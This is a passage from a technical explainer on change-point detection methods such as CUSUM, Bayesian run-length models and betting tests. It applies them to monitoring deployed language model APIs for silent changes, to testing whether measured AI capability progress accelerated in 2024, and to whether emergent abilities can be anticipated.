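The score S rises with each observation that fits the changed law better than the old one, and falls with each that fits the old law better. It never goes below zero, so a long quiet period can't push it so low that a later change takes longer to detect. The alarm goes off when S passes a threshold h.

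For normal observations with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean may rise from zero to δ, the added term is δ(x − δ/2). With δ = 1 it is simply x − 0.5. Suppose that a developer tests a model on a fixed pool of queries every day and gets these standardised risk scores:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation x | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
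| Added term | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| CUSUM score S | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

With a threshold of 3, the alarm goes off on day 8, even though no single day is two standard deviations above the old mean. That threshold produces a false alarm about every 120 days, which may be too often if each alarm takes a day to investigate.

Raising the threshold to ln(A) guarantees an average of at least A observations between false alarms. After the change, the score gains δ²/2 per observation on average, so it needs about

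ln(A) ÷ (δ²/2) = 2 ln(A)/δ²

observations to reach the threshold. With A = 10,000, the delay is about 18 observations for a shift of one standard deviation and 74 for a shift of half a standard deviation. Halving the shift makes the delay four times as long. Making false alarms ten times rarer, by contrast, adds only about five observations to the first delay, because A enters through its logarithm.

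The true interval between false alarms at this threshold is several times longer than the guaranteed A. If the developer lowers the threshold until the interval is exactly 10,000, standard approximations give average delays of about 15 and 49 instead of 18 and 74. In 1971 Lorden proved that when false alarms have to be rare, no other method can have a much shorter worst-case delay.

This result assumes that the developer knows both the old distribution and the new one. She can estimate the old one from past data, but CUSUM accumulates any error in the estimated mean. She rarely knows the size of the shift. If she designs the score for δ = 1 and the mean rises by only 0.4, the added term averages −0.1, and the score keeps falling back to zero. She can run several scores at once, each designed for a different shift, but then has to raise the thresholds to keep the overall false alarm rate the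 same.

### Run lengths and bets

In 2007, Fearnhead and Liu, and separately Adams and MacKay, proposed *Bayesian online detection*, which keeps a probability for every possible *run length*, the time since the last change. Each new observation either continues the current run or starts a new one. The method weights each possible run length by how well it predicted the observation.

Suppose the developer expects a change once in 100 observations, and the current run is long. The next observation is surprising, with a density of 0.02 under the current run's forecast and 0.10 under the broad forecast for a new run. The weights are 0.99 × 0.02 for continuing and 0.01 × 0.10 for a new run, so the probability of a change is about 5%. Two more observations arrive near the same new level. Each still has a density of 0.02 under the old run's forecast, but the forecast for a run that began with the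 first surprise now reflects the new level, and their densities under it are 0.30 and 0.35. The probability that a change occurred at or after the first surprising observation rises to 45% and then 93%.

A forecaster can use these probabilities to weight an average of the forecasts from the different runs. This method had the highest F1 score in van den Burg and Williams's comparison when the researchers chose the settings knowing the correct answers, but with default settings it did no better than the baseline. The probabilities depend on the assumed frequency of changes and on the forecast for a new run, and a developer with a short record has little evidence about either.

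*Betting-based tests* offer a guarantee that needs fewer assumptions. Suppose that a provider promises a failure rate of at most 1%. The tester starts with an imaginary capital of 1. She doubles it after each failure and multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 after each success. If the rate is exactly 1%, these bets are fair, because

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1.

If the rate is lower, she loses money on average. If the promise is true, the chance that her capital ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, by an inequality Ville proved in 1939. She can therefore check her capital after every query, stop whenever she likes, and reject the promise if it reaches 20. After ten failures and 300 successes, her capital would be about 49. The queries needn't be independent, as long as each one's chance of failure, given everything that has happened before it, is at most 1%.

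A single series of bets works badly if the change comes late. At a steady 1%, after 1,000 queries the tester would typically have only about 4% of her capital left, and would have to win back the loss after the change. One remedy is to start a new series with a fresh stake at every query and raise the alarm when the total capital across all series reaches A. The average time between false alarms is then at least A queries. CUSUM is closely related. When each bet multiplies the capital by f₁(x)/f₀(x), the exponential of the CUSUM score is the capital of the series that has the most.

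### Watching deployed models

Users of language models have good reason to watch for changes. In 2025, someone altered the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, three times. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as online change-point detection, where the change may be in the prompts, the model, its tools, the documents it searches, or its rules about what to refuse.

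*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap monitor for detecting changes in a model. It sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. Some providers also return the log probabilities of the five to 20 most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because providers process many users' requests together. The monitor therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests and measures how far the averages have moved between two periods. In tests on five open models, it could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives.

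They then monitored 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months, a combined 42.8 years of observation, or about 375,000 hourly checks. An ordinary 5% test would have produced almost 19,000 false alarms. Instead, they compared each 24-hour window with the one before it and reported a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

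The monitor reported 37 suspected changes on 29 services, just under one per service per year. All but three were on models whose parameters are public, where users might expect the most stability. No provider confirmed a specific change, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, Chauvin and colleagues cannot calculate how many alarms were false or how many changes they missed. They suggest CUSUM as a possible improvement because it would add up small shifts that never pass the 12-standard-deviation rule. However, 189 CUSUM scores, each with a false alarm every 10,000 hours, would together produce one about every 53 hours.

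Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through a large gateway returned log probabilities, so a monitor has to work from the text for the rest. *You've Changed* (2025) compares the distributions of simple features, such as word count and the share of long words, in two samples of a model's answers. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and finds that this can tell language models apart if the samples are large enough. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tries to reduce the number of queries and tests its method on live services. These methods compare two samples taken at different times, so a user who repeats the comparison every hour still has to control the false alarms that accumulate.

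The letter "x" never changes, so an alarm from that monitor points to the model or the equipment it runs on. An alarm from live traffic could also come from a change in the queries. In the earlier example, more medical queries tripled a frozen model's overall failure rate. Huang, Peters and Pfister (2024) formalize this distinction in *Causal Change Point Detection and Localization*. They call a moment a causal change point only if no subset of the measured inputs keeps the same relationship to the outcome across it. If the failure rate for each type of query stays the same while the mix of types shifts, the moment doesn't count. They tested the method on simulated data with linear relationships, and an unmeasured cause that affects both the inputs and the outcome can mislead it. A developer can often get the same information more simply by running a fixed set of queries alongside live traffic.

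### What an alarm says about the future

After an alarm, the old record loses much of its value. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* warns that a developer may have to suspend guarantees calibrated on the old data and build new ones. Hansen finds no good theory of forecasting after a break. In practice, he advises using only the data since the break, but he cites work by Pesaran and Timmermann showing that the best forecast also uses some earlier data. Earlier data helps for the same reason that ignoring a weak trend can improve a flood forecast.

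In the slope example, a forecaster who keeps the old slope of 8 points a year is wrong by 7. One who fits only the new releases has a typical error of 12.7 after two months, 6.4 after four and 4.0 after six. So for the first two months, the old slope gives the better forecast even if the forecaster knows it is out of date.

An alarm comes after the change, so it helps with a forecast only if the change persists or the harm comes later. An alarm after 18 days is useful if the altered model will stay in service for a year. The alarm probably never goes off if the provider reverses the change after a weekend, and it comes too late if the first bad output is a catastrophe.

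The choice of what to monitor can shorten the delay. Suppose an update raises a model's failure rate from one in 100,000 queries to ten in 100,000, and users send 10,000 queries a day. A CUSUM on the failures, with a threshold that allows at most one false alarm in ten years on average, needs about 124,000 queries to raise an alarm, which takes 12 days and about 12 failures. If the update only doubles the failure rate, the delay is about 15 months, with some 90 failures. A monitor of log probabilities could detect the same update within a day or so, after about one failure in the tenfold case. It would respond just as strongly to a harmless update, so the developer would still have to measure the new failure rate.

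## Testing whether AI progress has changed speed

To forecast AI progress from past trends, researchers need to know whether its pace has changed. A single benchmark is a poor measure of pace because scores stay close to zero while it is too hard for models and close to 100% once it is too easy. In between, scores can shoot up within a year even if progress is steady. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into a capability index and look for changes in how fast it rises.

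### How a capability index is built

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the source of the scores in earlier sections. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the study. The method gives every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

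score = 1/{1 + exp[−α(C − D)]}.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope, α, determines how steeply the score rises around that point. The paper estimates GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of 12% for GPT-4 and 90% for GPT-5. On WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, it predicts 83% and 93%. The same gap in capability therefore changes the predicted score by 78 percentage points on the invented benchmark and 10 on WinoGrande.

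Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to make the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared, because other models and benchmarks link them. The fit does not use release dates, so it does not assume any trend over time.

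The scale for capability and difficulty is arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if you add 1 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every benchmark's slope. The paper sets the scale by fixing WinoGrande's difficulty and slope. Epoch's public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one of the paper's units worth about 24 index points. The choice of scale doesn't affect a slope ratio, which is the rate of progress after a chosen break date divided by the rate before it, because both rates are in the same units.

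Noise is a bigger problem. In Epoch's December 2025 data, the interval for GPT-5 Pro's index score runs from 148 to 153, but the one for Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model with few benchmark results, runs from 82 to 110. A single score also hides differences in skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its index score predicted, while several Claude models did worse on a benchmark that uses images. If testers added more coding benchmarks, Anthropic's scores would probably rise without any change in its models.

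### The 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI tested whether progress on its index changed speed, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that set a new record and fitted one straight line to them, then two lines that meet at a break date, trying 5,000 possible dates. The best-fitting break date was 8 April 2024. Record scores rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85, which Epoch describes as a 90% acceleration.

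Epoch tested how much the result depended on particular models by repeatedly resampling its data with replacement and refitting the lines. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the change. Across 2,000 samples, two lines scored better than one about 80% of the time on the BIC and 90% of the time on a measure that penalizes extra parameters less.

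Epoch published the scores, so readers can refit the lines with other break dates. The table shows the remaining squared error in each case and gives rates in index points a year.

| Break date | Squared error | Rate before | Rate after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 237 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 1 |
| Mid-November 2023 | 160 | 7.4 | 14.6 | 2.0 |
| 8 April 2024 | 138 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| 12 September 2024 | 159 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 1.85 |
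| 12 September 2024, with a jump in level | 133 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 1.6 |

Allowing for a break in April reduces the squared error by 42%. W, as defined in the last section, is about 9.3. This falls between Andrews's two 5% cutoffs of 8.68 and 9.71, so the evidence from these 17 scores alone is borderline. The cutoffs are less reliable here because the record is short and its early scores are much noisier than the late ones.

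The data provide even less evidence about the date of any change. A break in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (on the 12th), fits about as well as one in November 2023, when no model set a record. Testing "placebo" dates, on which nothing in particular happened, would turn up some that fit as well as the real milestone.

The first reasoning models could have caused the change, even though Epoch's interval for its date ends a few weeks before they came out. Epoch required the two lines to meet. If the level jumped in September 2024 and the rate rose at the same time, the steeper line would have to start earlier to reach the new level. The model in the last row of the table drops that requirement. It fits slightly better than the April break, but uses one more parameter, and shows a jump of 4.7 points with a slope ratio of only 1.6. Part of the 90% acceleration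 may therefore have been a one-off gain. This matters for forecasts because a one-off gain adds the same amount to every later year, while a faster rate adds more each year.

The earlier rate also varied. The record rose by 7.2 points in the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but by only 1.5 in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. If the baseline covered only those 13 months, the slope ratio would be above ten. Epoch reports that leaving out models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions. Progress sped up with either baseline, but the size of the speedup depends on whether the baseline is the whole period since 2021 or only the lull after GPT-4.

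One of the 17 scores also appears to be wrong. The December data listed Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024. By September 2026, Epoch AI listed a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7, so the December entry probably combined the later version's score with the earlier version's date. Removing that entry makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet the record of mid-2024. The best break date then stays in the spring of 2024, and the slope ratio rises to about 2.0.

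### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures their progress in human working time. It records how long people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates each model's 50% *time horizon*, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In the data Epoch used, the time horizon rises from five minutes for GPT-4 to 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The last figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes.

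Analysts usually take the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. Epoch AI found that this line became steeper in October 2024, with progress 40% faster afterward. A speedup of that size would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. According to Ho and colleagues, METR's researchers had identified a possible change in doubling time from seven months to four during 2024, which would make progress 75% faster.

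Ho and colleagues also found that their capability scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85). Their formula implies that the time horizon doubles with about every 4.5 index points. The index rates before and after April 2024 therefore translate into doubling times of 6.4 and 3.5 months, close to the figures from METR's researchers. Both measures show progress speeding up in 2024, though Epoch's estimates of the size of the change, 90% and 40%, are far apart. The two measures are not fully independent, because they follow many of the same models, so a few unusually good releases would raise both.

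### Eight curves instead of two

A test that compares one straight line with two can make a smooth curve look like a break, and Epoch AI's first analysis did not include a smooth curve. Epoch's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible trends. These included a single straight line, a line with at most one break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, several smooth accelerating curves, and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

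Epoch tested each curve by prediction, a method called *expanding-window cross-validation*. It fitted the curve to the data up to a certain date, measured how far its predictions missed the later results, then added one observation and repeated the process. The main comparison used results up to six months ahead, a horizon that Epoch chose in advance. It ran the test on four measures of capability:

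- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index of mathematical ability, built from results on individual questions;
- an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. The separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted these best, and reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such tight limits. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too short a record to detect a break reliably.

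Epoch could not determine the growth rate, because several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines. For example, suppose three forecasters agree that a capability index is rising by 16 points a year today and was rising by 8 three years ago. The first thinks the rate jumped once and will now stay at 16. The second thinks the rate grows by the same amount every year, and the third thinks it doubles every three years.

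| Time from now | Constant rate | Rate grows by the same amount each year | Rate doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| One year | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Three years | 48 | 60 | 69 |

The forecasts differ by half a point after six months, much less than the error in a typical model's score. After three years, they differ by 21 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Testing six-month predictions can therefore show that a single straight line is wrong without showing which curve to use for a longer forecast.

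The separate lines also benefit from hindsight. The first training period for the index ended in June 2024, before there were any reasoning models to which a second line could be fitted. A forecaster at the time could only have extended the existing trend. Ho and colleagues tried this with the data available at the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date, just before the first reasoning models, because it was the worst time to extend a straight line.

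Epoch AI updated the comparison in September 2026 and found that the record had risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. There is little sign of a second acceleration. The record rose by 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 12.5 points in the 10 months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026. Both rates are about 15 points a year. The error in Fable 5's score alone gives the second rate a standard error of more than 2 points a year, so a modest change in speed could have gone undetected.

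### How soon a doubling would show

Ho and colleagues also tested how quickly their index would reveal an acceleration, using simulated records for which they knew the true rate of progress. Their example has 600 models spread over ten years, 30 benchmarks, and progress that doubles in speed at the start of 2027. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers rebuilt the index from the benchmark scores alone, found the best break date, and counted an acceleration as detected when the slope ratio passed a threshold.

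When all models sped up and noise was moderate, the method detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time, and the method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a doubling.

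Detection in two to three months is much faster than the roughly ten months in the last section's table. One reason is that the simulation has 60 models a year, while the table assumed a new record only every two months. The other is that the method reports accelerations much more readily. When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the time series. A slope estimated from two or three months of data varies so much that it can easily look twice as steep as the old one by chance. This may also explain why the true size of the acceleration mattered so little.

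An alarm from such a method should change a forecaster's mind only slightly. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has recently doubled in speed, and the method never misses a doubling. The probability after an alarm is

0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) ≈ 23%.

Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and suggest that more principled techniques from sequential testing might reduce the false alarms.

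On the real data, the same procedure found a break around April 2024, with the rate of progress rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The slope ratio is 1.95, just below the threshold of 2, so the method did not count this as a detection. That result reflects the choice of threshold more than it reflects AI progress, because with an uncertainty as large as in Epoch's later analysis, 1.95 and 2.05 are not meaningfully different.

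### Could the scale have created the break?

Stretching one part of an index's scale can create a break, though changing the index's units cannot. Capability is not observed directly, so it must be estimated from benchmark results. In the formula, α(C − D) is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and α is the benchmark's slope. If a company's models raise these log-odds by 2 in a year on a benchmark with a slope of 4, their capability has risen by 0.5. If the fit wrongly puts the slope at 2, their capability appears to have risen by 1.

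If the fit made this mistake on the benchmarks introduced in 2024, progress would seem to double in speed that year even if its real speed had not changed. The leading companies would all seem to speed up together, because their models take the same benchmarks. A break shared by several companies is therefore not strong evidence of a real change unless it also appears on other scales. Such errors are most likely on new benchmarks, because few models do well on them at first. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

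Whether progress has accelerated also depends on the scale used to measure it, and more data cannot settle which scale to use. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows at a constant rate on a logarithmic scale but at an increasing rate in minutes. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the scale behind a claim of acceleration relates to what she cares about.

Ho and colleagues found that fixing the scale with a different benchmark changed the estimated capabilities very little. They also refit the model 100 times, leaving out a random set of benchmarks each time, and the average rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the refits. This shows that no small group of benchmarks drives the overall trend, but it does not test the slope ratio. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% predicted scores about equally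 well, so the data are not enough to determine which curve gives the true scale.

They also checked whether companies had tuned their models to well-known benchmarks. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results companies publish than on others, a gap equal to less than three months of progress. Randomly dividing the benchmarks into groups often produced differences nearly as large.

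The other measures in Epoch AI's comparison provide a better reply to the objection. METR's scale, which is based on the time people need for a task rather than a benchmark's estimated difficulty, also shows an acceleration. Epoch built the WeirdML index with nearly the same formula as the mathematics index and found no acceleration, which suggests that the formula does not automatically produce breaks.

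These replies make it unlikely that the 2024 acceleration is purely a product of the scale, but they do not show that progress sped up across all kinds of tasks. All three measures that sped up depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Developers can train models on these tasks by rewarding correct answers, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check.

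### Anthropic's test for a twofold acceleration

The AI company Anthropic uses slope ratios to help decide whether its models are speeding up AI research itself. It worries about a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes two ways a model can cross it. The model could be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI automation could dramatically speed up progress, for example by doubling its pace.

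Only acceleration caused by AI counts towards the threshold. Extra staff or computing power could also double the pace of progress without starting a feedback loop. Anthropic therefore uses the overall rate of progress mainly to rule out acceleration caused by AI. It reasons that AI is probably not causing an acceleration if the rate hasn't changed, but it has to investigate the cause of any increase.

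This reasoning has two gaps. The first is that a change takes time to detect. The company wants its threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, but even a near-doubling in the speed of progress could go unnoticed for most of a year if record-setting models come out every two months.

Second, a slowdown elsewhere can hide AI's contribution. For example, people working alone might once have improved the models by 14 points a year but now manage only 7 because good ideas have become harder to find. If AI adds another 7, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, yet the slope ratio is exactly 1.

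### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, for cyber defence. To judge the model's effect on the trend, Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic then placed the break in the trend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn and compared the slopes on either side. The slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the break date.

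The range is wide because the later line is fitted to very few models. The rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break is at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is at Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before Mythos Preview. Over two months, a one-point error in Mythos Preview's score changes the later rate by 6 points a year and the slope ratio by about 0.4. The error may well be larger, because most of Anthropic's benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview and few remain that can measure its score precisely.

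Anthropic refitted the index without some groups of benchmarks and models, and the size of the trend's upward bend varied considerably. It also refitted the index as it would have looked at each earlier release. This is a sensible check, because if every new record had looked like a break in the trend when it came out, another apparent break would be weak evidence of a real change. Anthropic accepts that the trend bent upwards, but gives four reasons to think that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

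First, Anthropic traced the gains to specific advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who said the models available at the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the details of the research are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information, but other readers have to trust the company's account.

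Its second reason is that a bend in the trend up to Mythos Preview can reflect only the help that earlier models gave, while the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview will do for its successors. This is a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but it does not show that AI played no part. If earlier models had caused the bend, a stronger model would be more worrying.

Anthropic's third reason is that faster work does not speed up progress by the same amount. In a survey, its technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, and working faster does not supply it. Anthropic estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

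If progress grows as productivity raised to a power e, known as the elasticity, the result is sensitive to the value of e. If a 40-fold productivity gain is needed to double progress, e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. With an elasticity of 0.4, the factor would be 1.7, and a gain of less than sixfold would double progress. With an elasticity of 0.5, a fourfold gain would be enough. The survey answer is a rough guess, so this argument can make a doubling seem unlikely but cannot rule it out.

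Anthropic followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had carried out a plan that a person specified. The company acknowledges that it checked only positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody reported.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. Its main reason, rather than the slope ratio, was that the model did not seem close in daily use to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the surrounding tools. Outside testers found that the model rediscovered four of the five main insights in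 an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but was overconfident and tested its ideas too little. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. A straight line fitted to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend, while Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, within the normal scatter. This is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was a one-off gain, because the two models came out so close together that Mythos Preview had little time to help with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also did not set a record, so it is not included in the slope ratio.

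Later record-setting models will be more informative. If Mythos Preview was a one-off gain and the old rate continues, Anthropic's record in April 2027 should still be about 5.8 points above the old line. If the rate has permanently doubled, the record should be about 19 points above that line.

Epoch AI's public scores give an early look, on a different scale. Anthropic's best score rose by about 14 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It then rose by 7.5 points in the four months to Claude Fable 5, or 22 points a year. But no later Claude model in the data had beaten Fable 5 by 1 September, and measuring up to that date lowers the rate since Opus 4.6 to 13 points a year, slightly below the earlier 14.

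## Signs that may come before a jump

A slope ratio can show that progress has sped up, but only after developers have released models at the new pace. An earlier warning requires a precursor, and researchers have two main reasons to expect one. An ability may improve gradually while the score that people watch stays flat, in which case a finer measure would show the improvement sooner. Or a system nearing a tipping point may lose stability and recover more and more slowly from small disturbances. Either sign is useful only if it rarely appears when no jump follows.

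### Sudden scores from gradual improvement

Suppose a model has to write a 20-token answer, and a test counts the answer as correct only if every token is correct. If each token is independently correct with probability p, the model's score is p²⁰. The table compares this with the score for five-token answers.

| Accuracy per token | Score, 20-token answers | Score, 5-token answers |
|---|---|---|
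| 0.80 | 1% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 59% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 77% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 95% |

At a per-token accuracy p of 0.70, only about one 20-token answer in 1,250 is entirely correct, so a model would probably score zero on a test of 200 questions. A forecaster who records only the score would see no progress for several generations of models and then a steep rise. If she also records the per-token accuracy, she can extend its trend to calculate when the score will rise. This calculation is less reliable if errors cluster, because then more answers are entirely correct than p²⁰ implies.

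Researchers argued for years about how many real jumps this explains. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA models did so at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

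In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed these jumps to the researcher's choice of metric in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They rescored the same model outputs with different metrics. Quanta Magazine reported that when they scored models on addition problems by the share of digits they got right, scores rose gradually with model size instead of jumping.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual gains, and found that on six tasks small models already gave the correct answer a higher probability while their scores were still near chance. But they also pointed to jumps on multiple-choice tests, where an answer has no parts that could earn partial credit.

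A jump that depends on the metric can still matter in practice, because a program with one wrong line may not run. But forecasters can use the explanation by Schaeffer and colleagues to anticipate such jumps.

### Jumps that remain under a continuous metric

Some jumps remain when researchers change the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly they predict the next token of ordinary text. On some tasks, the ability appeared only once the loss fell below a threshold, whether or not the metric was continuous. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found the same on MMLU and on a test of common sense when models were scored by the probability of the correct answer.

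Abrupt changes also appear within single training runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures of the text small models produced, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers still cannot tell in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works.

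*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that testers also separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, and remove worked examples from them before calling an ability emergent. Removing the examples matters because a large model may only be better at inferring the task from them.

If a jump still appears under a continuous metric, that metric gives no warning of it. For example, the probability a model assigns to the correct answer on a four-choice question can stay near 25% until the jump, just as its score does. A flat record also may not reflect a permanent limit. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its design might be the cause. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM, a later model of the same general design, scored above chance once it had 540 billion parameters.

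### Different runs, different jumps

Developers start training from random parameter values, which they set with a number called a *seed*. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on addition, changing only the seed, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could do the task and those that mostly could not. Depending on which seeds the researchers chose, the record could rise smoothly with size or jump.

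An invented example shows how this misleads a forecaster. Suppose that 10% of small models, 50% of medium models and 90% of large models learn a skill. The share of models that learn the skill rises steadily with size, but a developer who trains one model of each size will see a single clean jump 81% of the time. The jump is equally likely to fall between small and medium or between medium and large, so repeating the three runs could easily move it. At best, she could have forecast the probability that her next model would have the skill.

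*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. It found that models improved sharply at random times during training, when they learned which earlier words they had to use for a task. Barez and colleagues, however, describe a comparison in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages of training across seeds, although some runs differed substantially. Companies usually train their largest models only once, so they cannot check whether that run is one of the exceptions.

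### Measuring progress inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look for changes before they affect its answers. The best-understood example is *grokking*, in which a network suddenly learns to answer new examples long after memorising its training examples. In a common test, addition on a clock face (where 9 + 5 = 2), the network soon gets all its training sums right but stays near chance on new ones for a long time.

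In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out from the parameters of such a network that it added using trigonometric identities. They defined *progress measures*, continuous quantities that track how much of this calculation is in place, and applied them to copies of the network saved earlier in training. As Barez and colleagues explain, the calculation had been forming throughout the plateau. The score jumped when the calculation was complete and further training had removed the memorised answers.

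Researchers have found similar sequences in language models. In one study, a model developed attention patterns that followed the grammar of a sentence before it improved on a grammar test. Suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement, which shows that the sign and the ability are causally linked. In another study, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau that ended in rapid learning.

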